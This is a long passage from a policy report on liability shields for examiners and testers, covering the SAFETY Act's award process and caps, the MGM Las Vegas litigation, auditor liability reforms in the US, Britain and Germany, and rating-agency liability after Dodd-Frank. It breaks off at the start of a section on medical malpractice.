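The SAFETY Act is a working example of a liability cap backed by required insurance. The Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, as it is formally named, became law on November 25, 2002, as part of the act that created the Department of Homeland Security. Congress passed it so that the threat of lawsuits would not keep useful defenses against terrorism off the market. One attack could bring claims large enough to ruin a company that had sold a scanner or guarded a building, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, had disrupted the market for insurance against such claims.

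*Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* (2008), a White House review of the program, reports that companies had held back military technology with civilian uses because of concerns about liability insurance. As evidence, it cites large claims over attacks on the World Trade Center, including what it describes as a $2 billion judgment over the 1993 bombing. Claims of that size make the fear of lawsuits reasonable, but they don't show how much technology companies kept off the market because of it.

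Most sellers that the Act protects are not testers. The Act still matters to testers because "technology" includes services and the department's regulation also protects laboratories that test an approved product.

### One application, from filing to award

A company that makes a scanner for finding explosives in luggage, for example, can first consult the Office of SAFETY Act Implementation, which runs the program for the Department of Homeland Security. It then files an application with evidence that the scanner works and details of its insurance, including the limits, exclusions and price of its policies. The department's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) set out this process. They were still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The office has 30 days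 to decide whether the application is complete, and the department warns that it will treat an application without enough evidence as incomplete.

Reviewers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the department, then examine the scanner. Itle's *Countering Terrorism One Technology at a Time* describes a pool of more than 100 trained experts, including retired federal law-enforcement officers and scientists from the national laboratories. They review a product's design, laboratory tests, manufacturing and performance in use, or a service's written procedures, staff qualifications and record of past jobs. The institute's analysts combine the experts' scores with customer surveys and their own research. They also study the company's insurance and the claims it might face.

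The reviewers may consider results from an independent laboratory that the company hired, so a favorable report can help the company get the liability shield.

The department's Under Secretary for Science and Technology makes the decision. The regulation allows 90 days once the application is complete, and the Under Secretary can add another 45 days without giving a reason. Applicants have no right to appeal a denial. After an approval, the applicant has 30 days to confirm in writing that it has bought the required insurance.

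The Act's criteria for approval, printed in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), include the technology's effectiveness, its readiness for use, the scientific evidence, the danger to the public without the technology, and the size of the claims the seller might face. Another criterion is a substantial likelihood that the technology "will not be deployed" without the Act's protection. Strict enforcement of that criterion would limit awards to technologies that needed the shield, but the regulation lets the Under Secretary approve a technology that fails one or more of the criteria. In Itle's list, the criterion also covers technology that would have "less than optimal deployment" without protection, which could include almost any product whose maker wants more sales.

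### The three awards

The scanner company could receive one of three awards, depending on the strength of its evidence. The Department of Homeland Security's *SAFETY ACT*, a one-page summary for companies, describes the evidence in general terms, and the regulation gives most of the other details.

| Award | Evidence of effectiveness | Duration | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental Testing and Evaluation Designation | Promising, but needs more proof | Normally no more than 3 years | Liability cap for specified tests or uses |
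| Designation | Proven, with confidence that the results will repeat | 5 to 8 years, renewable | Liability cap |
| Certification | Consistently proven, with high confidence that it will last | Same as the Designation | Liability cap and the government contractor defense |

A Designation protects every scanner the company sells during its term, even if an attack happens years after the Designation expires. The developmental award is narrower because it applies only to attacks during its term, and the department can end it at any time. It lets a company test an unfinished product in the field without risking unlimited claims if terrorists strike during the trial. It would not help with claims for property damage caused by the trial itself if there were no attack.

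All three awards limit lawsuits in the same ways. Under the regulation, victims can sue only the seller, and only in federal court. The court generally applies the law of the state where the attack happened, so in an ordinary negligence claim victims must still prove that the seller was careless. They cannot recover punitive damages or interest for the time before the judgment. Only people with physical injuries can recover for pain or distress, and the seller pays only its own share of those damages. The court also subtracts from the damages whatever a victim can collect elsewhere because of the attack, such as insurance benefits.

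Certification adds a defense that judges first developed for federal contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that state design-defect law must sometimes give way when it would make a government contractor liable. Under the SAFETY Act, courts presume that this defense applies to a certified seller, even one that sells only to private stadiums and never built anything to government specifications. Before certifying a technology, the department must review its design and conclude that it will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. In the department's view, the defense then bars claims over defective design or failure to warn. *Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* describes the result as total immunity.

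A victim can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in what it told the department during the review. The regulation makes this harder by requiring clear and convincing evidence of a deliberate intent to deceive, a standard of proof that is not in the Act. The exception does not depend on how carefully the seller works afterward, so a certified seller that was honest in its application and later ignored a dangerous flaw in its design could still benefit from the presumption. The Bahamian immunity for ship surveyors gives less protection because it requires good faith in the work itself.

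The department keeps some control after approval. A seller must report any change that takes the product outside the description in its award, but not routine changes. If the department does not respond to a report within 60 days, the regulation treats the change as approved. The department also promises never to cancel an award retroactively because of a change. It made that promise after companies complained that victims' lawyers might use a minor alteration to strip away the protection.

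### How the department sets the cap

The cap equals the amount of liability insurance that the department requires the seller to carry, and it applies to all claims from one attack combined. In choosing the amount, the department can consider how much coverage the seller already has, how much similar companies carry, what insurers offer, how customers will use the technology, and past losses from disasters with many casualties. The Act bars the department from requiring more insurance than the seller can reasonably buy on the world market, or so much that the cost would "unreasonably distort" the price of the technology.

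The cap therefore depends more on the insurance market than on the harm a failure could cause. Suppose the department requires the scanner company to carry $50 million of coverage, and an attack causes $500 million of harm for which the company would otherwise be liable. The victims can collect at most 10 percent of their losses from the company, however careless it was. If the same scanner protected a much larger crowd, the possible harm would grow, but the cap would stay the same unless the department revised it and insurers would sell more coverage.

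A seller that keeps the required insurance can lose little of its own money in a lawsuit, because its liability is capped at the policy limit. Like the insured tester in the worked example, it has a financial reason to be careful only if the insurer can judge its work. Judging that work may be difficult, because insurers have few claims to show them how well an anti-terrorism product performs.

A seller that lets its insurance lapse keeps the cap. The department can end the award if the seller fails to confirm its coverage, but the regulation preserves the cap for products already sold. Victims could then face a seller that owes at most $50 million and has no insurance to pay it.

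### What counts as an act of terrorism

These protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an act of terrorism occurred. Under the statute, the act must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States, and involve a weapon or method meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. Harm to American aircraft and ships counts even when it occurs abroad. The department holds that an attack in another country can qualify if it causes harm, including financial harm, in the United States. The definition does not mention political or religious motives.

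According to the Department of Homeland Security (2016), this determination is at the Secretary's discretion, and the Secretary cannot delegate it to the officials who run the program. Because the Secretary decides after the attack, a company cannot be certain in advance that the shield will protect it. The shield also does not cover everyday accidents, so if the scanner falls on a passenger, the passenger can sue as usual.

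### Two ways a tester can be protected

A tester can apply for an award for its own service. The regulation lists threat assessments, vulnerability studies and "other analyses relevant to homeland security" among the services that may qualify. A study of whether an AI model could help terrorists build a weapon might fit this wording, but a test for ordinary malfunctions probably would not, because a qualifying service must have an anti-terrorism purpose. The department has also said that a technical standard can qualify. If a body like the American Association of Blood Banks wrote standards for security equipment, it could apply for the protection that New Jersey's courts refused the association.

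Itle's examples of approved services mostly involve guarding places and people, such as Gillette Stadium's security program and companies that control access and manage crowds at concerts and sporting events. The Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* (2017) adds risk-assessment tools, which are closer to testing. Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson (2026), in *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, give the example of an airport that uses scanners, guards and cameras from several approved suppliers. The airport could seek its own award for overseeing the arrangement and checking its quality. That work resembles a tester's, except that the airport would be checking the security of its own site.

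A tester can also be protected without applying, through the seller of an approved technology. The regulation bars suits against the seller's contractors, and its definition of "contractor" expressly includes an independent laboratory that tests the technology's safety, performance or effectiveness. This applies whether the laboratory signed its contract before or after the award. If an approved scanner misses a bomb, victims can sue the seller up to the cap, but they cannot sue the laboratory, even if it tested the scanner carelessly.

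The laboratory therefore has immunity rather than the liability cap that a seller with only a Designation receives. It does not need to buy insurance, obtain a license or meet a minimum standard of effort to qualify. The department's own review of the scanner provides some check on the laboratory's work, since the institute's experts may notice a weak test. But that review happens mainly when the company applies for or renews an award, and the experts may rely on the laboratory's results.

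This immunity blocks missed-hazard claims after a terrorist attack, but not a false-alarm claim by a maker whose scanner failed the test, because the maker's lost sales do not arise from terrorism. A laboratory that doubts a scanner therefore has a legal reason to pass it, like the tester in the earlier example that was immune only from missed-hazard claims. This incentive would be weaker if the laboratory's contract prevented the maker from suing, or if the laboratory had a reputation to protect.

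Courts might not accept the Department of Homeland Security's view that only the seller can be sued. The Act allows the federal lawsuit only for injuries "proximately caused by sellers", but it does not explicitly rule out other defendants. The department argues that victims could otherwise get around the cap by suing a contractor, which would then demand repayment from the seller. But the Act also requires the seller's insurance to protect its contractors and customers "to the extent of their potential liability", which would make little sense if they had none. When companies pointed this out, the department decided that the insurance need cover only the seller. Ramish and colleagues note that customers who already benefit from a supplier's award often seek their own to cover possible gaps.

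### The lawsuits after the Las Vegas shooting

A mass shooting led to the first test of these provisions in court. On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock fired on a Las Vegas concert from the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel, killing 58 people and injuring hundreds. Victims accused MGM Resorts, which owned both the hotel and the concert ground, of providing poor security. A separate company, Contemporary Services Corporation, provided security at the concert, and its services had a SAFETY Act Certification.

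In July 2018 MGM began suing victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. In a complaint filed in Alaska, MGM Resorts (2018) argued that the victims' claims would inevitably involve security at the concert, including training and evacuation, and so could lead to losses for the security company. On its reading, the SAFETY Act would then govern every claim, and under the regulation only the security company could be sued. MGM had no award for its own security at the hotel and was relying entirely on its connection with a company that had one.

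MGM's argument also required the shooting to be an act of terrorism. The ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting* reported that the department had not designated the shooting as terrorism. MGM anticipated this objection, arguing that the Act requires no ideological motive or formal declaration, and that public statements by department officials showed that the attack met the definition. Brian Finch, a lawyer the journal interviewed, thought MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle" around the Act.

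No court decided who was right. MGM announced a settlement in October 2019, and a Nevada judge approved it the following year. JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) put the total at $800 million, of which insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million without admitting liability. *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, by MGM's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, counted more than 4,400 claimants, so the average payment was at most about $180,000. MGM then dropped its suits. JD Supra contributors who had followed the litigation knew of no other cases in which anyone had used a SAFETY Act award as a defense.

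If the courts had accepted MGM's argument, the victims could have sued only the security company, which could have claimed the government contractor defense. The victims might have received nothing from either company, even if they proved the hotel was careless. It is unclear from the settlement whether this risk reduced what they were paid.

The dispute also shows how long a company may have to wait to learn whether its shield works. The department wrote in 2006 that uncertain protection would not encourage companies to deploy anti-terrorism technology. Eleven years later, no court had answered the most basic questions about who had protection and when. A cautious seller or laboratory might still buy as much insurance, and turn down as many risky jobs, as it would without the Act.

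### The record of applications and awards

Between October 2003 and February 2005, the department approved only six technologies. A department spokesman defended its standards in Route Fifty's *Caught in the act* (2005), saying there was "a bar that must be reached". The department then changed its procedures and approved 68 more technologies over the next 14 months. It adopted the current regulation in June 2006, partly to make applying easier.

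*Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* reports that applications rose from 104 in 2006 to 170 in 2007, and awards from 66 to 84. The average processing time fell from 163 days to 113, and the average cost of processing an application fell from about $49,000 to $29,500. The department previously had a backlog, with some applications more than a year old.

Awards later fell short of the department's targets. It had aimed for 88 in 2012 and 93 in 2013, but Itle counts 73 and 60. There were 91 awards in fiscal year 2017, only slightly above the number ten years earlier. Of the 452 awards from fiscal year 2012 through 2017, about a third included Certification and 51 were developmental awards. Itle counts 934 awards in total over the program's first 14 years. Ramish and colleagues write that the department has approved "thousands" of products and services, but they give no source,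 and that would require awards to have become much more frequent after 2017. The Heritage Foundation found that companies had made little use of the Act for cybersecurity products by 2017, although Ramish and colleagues see growing interest.

The White House review rated the program "Effective". The program's long-term measures of success were the number of applications, the number of awards to new and innovative technologies, and the number of companies that applied to renew. The review also mentions outside reviews of the program's processes by the Homeland Security Institute, the insurance broker Marsh and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The Department of Homeland Security still tracks applications and review times in its *SAFETY Act Metrics*. None of these figures measures how many technologies reached the market because of the Act, how much testing it encouraged or how much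 care protected companies take.

### Why award counts cannot measure the effect

An award shows that a company wanted the shield and met the department's standard, but not what the company would have done without the shield. Many companies had probably started selling before they applied, because the department considers past government use and performance in the field as evidence. An award can also cover sales made before the department approved the technology. For a guard company that was already working at concerts, the award may have limited the company's liability for existing work without adding security.

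Applying is also voluntary, according to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies that apply may already have better evidence, better lawyers or larger customers than those that do not. They may also want the award as a selling point. Itle reports that buyers consult the department's list of approved products, and Ramish and colleagues expect private customers to prefer suppliers whose protection extends to them. An award could therefore shift sales from one scanner company to another without changing the number of scanners in use.

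Growth in applications is also hard to interpret. The department held 44 outreach events in 2007, up from 30 the year before, while simplifying the rules and working through the backlog. Any of these could explain the additional applications. Renewals are better evidence that companies value the award, since they have to repeat much of the work to keep it, though companies can value the protection even if it does nothing for the public.

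The most useful study would compare companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one. If the two groups were similar when they applied, later differences in sales, spending on tests or performance could show the shield's effect. Outside researchers would have trouble doing this because the department treats even the fact that a company applied as confidential. The department could do the study itself or give researchers access under a confidentiality agreement, as it does with the experts who review applications.

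The effect on care is even harder to measure, because a scanner may operate for years without encountering a bomb, so a clean record is weak evidence of care. Covert tests with imitation explosives would give better evidence, especially if they compared protected and unprotected products of the same type and age.

In its economic analysis of the 2006 regulation, the department acknowledged that the program might bring in more technologies with a lower average effectiveness. It reasoned that strong fear of lawsuits leaves only a few especially effective products on the market, and that a shield makes it worthwhile to sell weaker ones too. It tentatively concluded that the public would still benefit, but said it could not estimate the benefits in dollars.

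Weaker products can benefit or harm the public, depending on what they replace. Suppose 100 airports have scanners that catch 90 percent of bombs and another 100 have none. If the shield leads the second group to install scanners that catch 60 percent, the average effectiveness of scanners falls to 75 percent, but passengers at those airports are safer. If the first group switches to the weaker scanners because they are cheaper, its passengers are less safe. The number of awards would be the same in both cases.

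## Company auditors and credit rating agencies

Company auditors and credit rating agencies provide better evidence about liability than the SAFETY Act does. A scanner may never encounter a bomb, but companies go bankrupt every year, and researchers can then check whether the auditor or rating agency warned investors. An auditor checks a company's accounts, and a rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In both fields, the company being examined usually chooses the examiner and pays the fee. Legislatures and courts have also changed these examiners' liability several times since 1995, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

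### American auditors and warnings of failure

Auditors who doubt that a client will survive the coming year add a going-concern warning to their report. An auditor has missed a hazard if a client goes bankrupt without a warning, and may have raised a false alarm if a client survives after one.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for American investors to sue over misleading accounts. Investors must now state specific facts that strongly suggest deliberate or reckless misconduct before they can demand a defendant's documents. An auditor that did not knowingly break the law usually owes only its own share of the damages. Before the Act, it could owe the whole amount if its client was bankrupt. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) describes a significant reduction in accounting firms' liability for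 publicly traded clients. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) cites a claim by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, that the reduced threat of lawsuits can influence how auditors behave.

Geiger and Raghunandan had already looked for such an influence in the audit reports of 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. They adjusted for each company's size and financial stress, whether it had defaulted on its debts, how long the auditor took to report, and how soon bankruptcy followed. After the Act, auditors were less likely to have given a warning before the bankruptcy, although the Act had also turned the profession's own rules on these warnings into law, which should have encouraged more of them. In the Journal of Accountancy (2001), they noted that fewer early warnings could bring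 auditors more scrutiny from the public and legislators, but that false alarms could harm auditors' reputations.

A sample of bankrupt companies contains no survivors, so it cannot show how many false alarms auditors raised. If auditors became more reluctant to issue warnings in general, they would have missed more failures and raised fewer false alarms, even if they worked as carefully as before.

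The timing also makes the Act's effect hard to isolate. All the major American audit firms had become limited liability partnerships at about the same time, which protected their partners' personal wealth. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, point out that studies of the Act, including one by Francis and Krishnan, lack a comparison group of auditors whose liability stayed the same. Francis and Krishnan suggest that the threat of lawsuits leads auditors to report more conservatively, which agrees with the bankruptcy results but doesn't separate the Act from the other changes of those years.

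In January 2008, the Supreme Court reduced liability again in *StoneRidge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta*, which restricted investors' suits against accountants, bankers and others who had played a secondary part in a company's fraud. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* treats the decision as a way to study liability separately from reputation, because the ruling did not affect investors' opinion of auditors. After the ruling, auditors accepted risky clients more readily and charged them lower fees. They also issued fewer going-concern warnings, although riskier clients should have led to more.

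Share prices of companies audited by the four largest firms fell in response to the ruling, especially for companies that were short of cash or likely to be sued. Investors apparently expected to recover less if something went wrong. This supports Dye's point that part of an audit's value is the chance to collect from the auditor. But the ruling came during a financial crisis, which also changed how risky many clients were.

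Fewer lawsuits do not necessarily mean better audits. Srinivasan (2017) found that since the 1995 Act, shareholders had brought fewer suits against auditors per year and courts had dismissed more of them. Better audits could not explain the whole decline. There was strong evidence that the Supreme Court's decision in *Janus v. First Derivative* (2011) had significantly reduced auditors' legal exposure.

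### Britain's limited liability partnerships

Britain provides a better comparison because some audit firms there accepted a shield and others did not. British auditors lost the option of limited liability after an accounting scandal in the late 1920s. After that, a partner in an ordinary partnership could lose personal savings because of another partner's mistake. Open claims against the six largest firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, according to figures Lennox and Li cite. Insurers became unwilling to cover these firms, and auditors lobbied the government for protection.

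From 2001, British firms could become limited liability partnerships. This status protects the personal wealth of partners who were not negligent, but the firm's assets and the negligent partner's personal wealth remain at risk. If a firm with $50 million of assets lost a $150 million lawsuit, only the negligent partner might have to contribute to the remaining $100 million.

The shield could increase or reduce care. Partners have less reason to check one another's work or pay for good training, but they have more reason to be careful themselves, because partners who were not negligent keep their savings.

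Lennox and Li compared 38 firms that switched with 57 that did not, using 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. They measured how each firm changed after switching and subtracted the change over the same years at firms that had not switched. This removes the effect of events that affected all auditors equally.

The firms that switched took on riskier work. The share of their clients that were publicly traded companies, whose auditors face more lawsuits, rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the share of their fees from these companies rose by 2.7 points. These are large increases, because public companies made up only 1.6 percent of the average firm's clients and 5.8 percent of its fees just before it switched. The firms' clients also had somewhat more debt after the switch, but the total number of clients did not change significantly.

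Lennox and Li found no decline in audit quality. They counted how often auditors qualified or otherwise modified their opinions, and measured how far clients' accounting adjustments departed from what their sales and assets would predict. Unusual adjustments can be a sign that a company is manipulating its profits. Neither measure changed significantly. Fees rose by an estimated 1.2 percent, with a margin of error ranging from a fall of about 1.5 percent to a rise of about 4 percent. Clients did not appear to demand a discount for the loss of protection.

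Lennox and Li also found no evidence that partners took money out of their firms, which Dye had predicted they would do. Among the 21 firms with published figures, the average partner's stake rose at 13 and fell at 8 between the year before the switch and the year after. However, many firms published no figures, and some partners could have moved money earlier.

In exchange for the shield, a limited liability partnership had to publish its accounts, and 32 of the 38 firms also had to hire another audit firm to check them. This gave a competitor access to confidential information about the firm's business, and the average firm lost an extra 0.55 clients a year to the competitor that audited it. When Lennox and Li asked firms why they had kept unlimited liability, eight of the 11 that replied said they wanted to keep their accounts private. A disclosure requirement can therefore discourage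 examiners from accepting a shield that has no other drawbacks.

Firms chose whether to switch, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the comparison could not account for. A Chinese study by Firth and colleagues, which Lennox and Li discuss, had a less favorable result. Between 2000 and 2004, auditors in unlimited partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions than auditors in limited liability corporations. Incorporation protects the negligent partner's savings too, which may explain why the results differed. Lennox and Li also suggest that Britain has other institutions that keep audit quality high and that China's were weaker.

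### Germany's liability cap and the Wirecard collapse

Germany had given auditors a much stronger shield. Section 323 of its Commercial Code capped their liability at €4 million for the audit of a listed company and €1 million for other audits. Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) notes that the cap applied even to gross negligence. In June 2020 the payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved those accounts for years. EY's maximum liability for a negligent audit was about 0.2 percent of the missing amount.

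That October the government proposed raising the cap to €20 million for ordinary negligence and removing it for gross negligence. Baker McKenzie's *Unlimited Liability for Auditors in Germany* (2020) reports that the aim was to encourage auditors to do better work, and that the auditors' professional institute publicly criticized the plan. It adds that, to recover more than the cap under the draft bill, the injured party had to prove intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. The final law took effect on July 1, 2021. Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity* gives the new cap for listed companies as €16 million, with no limit for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence.

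For a company of Wirecard's size, even €16 million is far below the possible harm. The new law therefore gives auditors a strong reason to avoid gross negligence but little financial reason to do more.

Shareholders gain little from a higher cap, because generally only the audited company can claim under this provision. Wirecard investors sued EY on other grounds, but a Bavarian court excluded their claims over EY's audit opinions for 2014 to 2018 from a collective procedure for investors (Heuking, 2025). The court reasoned that an auditor does not itself communicate its results to the capital market. Cardozo used a similar distinction in *Ultramares* to protect auditors from claims by lenders they had never dealt with.

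Researchers will struggle to measure the effect of the higher cap because the same law made many other changes. Bloomberg Tax's *How the Wirecard Case Has Impacted the German Audit Market* lists a ban on giving tax advice to listed and other major audit clients, a ten-year limit on a firm's appointment and a five-year limit for the partner in charge. Any of these could have changed audit quality even if the cap had stayed the same.

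### How rating agencies avoided expert liability

American credit rating agencies had a different kind of shield. Companies that sell securities to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement quotes an expert, such as an auditor, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the expert liable to investors for misleading statements unless it can show that it investigated reasonably. Investors do not have to prove that the expert meant to deceive them. An expert must consent before a company quotes its work, but SEC Rule 436(g) let companies quote credit ratings without the agency's consent, so agencies avoided expert liability.

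Many observers blamed the 2008 financial crisis partly on agencies that had given high ratings to risky mortgage securities. The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on July 21, 2010, repealed Rule 436(g). According to Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013), a company then had to file the agency's consent, and an agency that consented became liable as an expert.

On the day of the signing, Cleary Gottlieb's *Ratings Disclosures in Registered Offerings* (2010) warned companies that the main agencies were unwilling to consent to the use of their ratings in prospectuses. This created a serious problem for sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as car loans. If a sale depended on a rating, SEC rules required the seller to disclose the rating in the prospectus, which it could not do without the agency's consent. Hamilton (2011) writes that the public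 market for these securities froze on July 22. Ford Motor Credit, which finances car purchases, had to postpone a sale. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* names Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS as the agencies that had withdrawn their ratings from prospectuses.

The SEC's staff relented the same day, promising in a letter to Ford not to object if sellers of asset-backed securities left ratings out of the prospectus. Hamilton (2010) reports that the promise covered only sales that began before January 24, 2011. Seward & Kissel quotes the staff as saying they wanted to ease the transition. Ford then sold $1.387 billion of securities, more than the $1.08 billion it had planned. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty* says the terms were better for Ford than the company had first indicated.

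On November 23, 2010, the SEC (2010) staff sent Ford a second letter. An industry representative quoted in Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* claimed that the whole public market would have closed in late January without it. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), ten organizations and individuals asked the SEC to end the temporary arrangement, which was still in place.

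The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undermining Congress, which had expected the repeal to make agencies liable. It thought section 11 would usefully give agencies a duty of competence. It also argued, as Hamilton reports, that the SEC could have recognized new agencies willing to consent. But such agencies would have needed time to build a reputation, and Ford wanted to sell its securities that week.

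The agencies had refused only to let companies quote their ratings in a legal filing. They continued to rate securities, and the SEC's letter allowed sellers to use those ratings without putting them in the prospectus. The episode shows that established examiners will avoid new liability if they lose little by doing so, but not that they would have stopped examining securities. Because the SEC gave way so quickly, nobody learned whether the agencies would have consented later or asked for a higher fee.

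### Whether greater liability made ratings more accurate

Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act did increase the agencies' liability. Courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech, so investors had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the Act, investors can instead show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Act also lets the SEC suspend an agency from rating a class of securities if its ratings prove inaccurate.

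Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found that rating agencies became more cautious but not more accurate after the act. They compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 to July 21, 2010, with 8,019 from the following 22 months, all for bonds of American nonfinancial companies. They counted a speculative-grade rating (below BBB-) as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year.

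| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act | Comparison after adjusting for company finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB- (higher) | Odds of a speculative rating 1.19 times as high |
| False warnings, as a share of announcements | 44.8% | 39.2% | Odds 1.84 times as high |
| Average change in bond price around a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% | Not adjusted |
| Average change in share price around a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% | Not adjusted |

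In the unadjusted data, average ratings rose and false warnings became less common after the Act, because companies were recovering from the recession. The evidence that agencies became more cautious is a statistical estimate that they gave companies with similar finances lower ratings after the Act than before it. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for economic growth and stock prices, and when they included only companies that had ratings both before and after the Act.

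They argue that the penalties were one-sided. An agency risks being penalized if it gives a high rating to a company that defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering ratings generally, without learning more about the companies. Investors then pay less attention to its downgrades, which would explain the smaller price changes. Price reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

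The effect was concentrated in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had little business. Earlier research suggested that Moody's and Standard & Poor's protect their reputations more carefully where they face less competition. In the quarter of cases with the smallest Fitch market share, the odds of a speculative rating more than doubled and the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. In other industries, rating levels did not change significantly. The threat of lawsuits seems to have mattered most where agencies also had valuable future business to lose, although liability and reputation are often treated as substitutes.

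The study could not test whether caution prevented missed hazards, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the Act. The count of false warnings is also a crude measure of error. A speculative rating means only that default is more likely, but the researchers counted it as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. Few speculative bonds default that soon, so nearly every speculative rating counted as a false warning. The results held when the researchers allowed two years for a default and when they counted only ratings of B+ or lower.

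The price changes are better evidence that downgrades became less informative, but liability may not be the only cause. The Dodd-Frank Act also ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies. The agencies said this would make little difference, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) describes evidence that downgrades became less timely. Investors react less to a downgrade if they already know the bad news.

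Recessions may also make agencies more cautious. Dimitrov and colleagues found lower ratings and more false warnings after the 2001 recession too. But the link with Fitch's market share appeared only around 2010 and grew stronger as the bill came closer to passing, which suggests that the Act had an effect of its own.

Later studies examined how agencies became more cautious and who was harmed. According to *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?*, agencies assigned ratings more uniformly after the Act, so companies with the same rating had more similar finances. This left less room for analysts' private judgment, which still contained useful information about credit risk. Agencies may have preferred formula-based ratings because they would be easier to defend in court. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that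 companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. They attribute this to companies' fear of a further downgrade.

This does not settle whether greater liability would improve ratings of mortgage securities, the ratings that prompted the reform. Dimitrov and colleagues excluded these securities because the market for them had changed too much after 2008. If agencies had been rating them too generously, lower ratings could have been more accurate.

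### Willingness, accuracy and the direction of errors

The evidence is most consistent about the direction of errors. American auditors gave fewer warnings when liability fell, and rating agencies gave more when it rose. The earlier example of passing and failing products predicts this pattern when most lawsuits concern missed hazards. But the pattern does not show whether examiners became better at distinguishing sound companies from unsound ones. Researchers would have to count misses and false alarms together to find that out. Geiger and Raghunandan's sample of bankrupt companies could show only misses, and the bond sample could show only false alarms.

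Of the studies on accuracy, the British one has the best design. It found no harm from a shield, but that shield was mild. Partners remained personally liable for their own negligence, and the firm could still lose all its assets. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of full immunity or a cap as low as Germany's.

Auditors in Britain and the United States took on riskier clients after their liability fell, which supports Block's prediction that liability drives examiners away from the cases that most need attention. But the total number of audits may not have changed, because British law requires companies above a certain size to be audited. Many of the public companies that limited liability partnerships gained as clients therefore probably came from other auditors.

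### Limits of the comparison with safety testing

Because audits are compulsory, it is hard to use these studies to predict how much voluntary testing a shield would produce. A large company that one auditor turns away has to find another, whereas a manufacturer that cannot find a willing tester may be free to sell its product untested. A shield could therefore increase safety testing much more than it increased audits, provided that manufacturers want the tests and fear of lawsuits is what keeps testers away.

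Auditors and rating agencies also examine the same companies repeatedly. An auditor that misses a problem one year may find it the next, and an agency can change a rating at any time. Both therefore have future business to protect, which may explain why British audit quality did not decline. Repeat business also gives them a reason to please the client. An experiment with factory auditors tested this problem by changing who paid them. A tester hired once, just before a product goes on sale, has fewer chances to correct a mistake and may have less future income at stake.

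Auditing and safety testing also differ in who bears the losses. The fall in share prices after *StoneRidge* suggests that investors notice when auditors become harder to sue. Lennox and Li took stable fees and contented clients as signs that a shield did no harm. Those signs would be much weaker evidence in safety testing, because people injured by a product may never have dealt with its maker.

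## Doctors' diagnostic tests and vaccine trials

Medicine can show more directly how liability affects the amount of testing, because a doctor decides patient by patient whether to order another scan, whereas an audited company has to find an auditor. American states have also rewritten malpractice law many times in the past forty years, mostly to limit what patients can recover. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 pieces of evidence on these reforms. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members gain from limits on malpractice suits, supported the research.

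Researchers have studied caps on noneconomic damages more than any other reform. These damages compensate patients for pain and other losses that have no price. California long limited them to $250,000, while Wisconsin set the limit at $750,000. Patients can still recover their medical bills and lost wages in full.

### Why fear of lawsuits can increase testing

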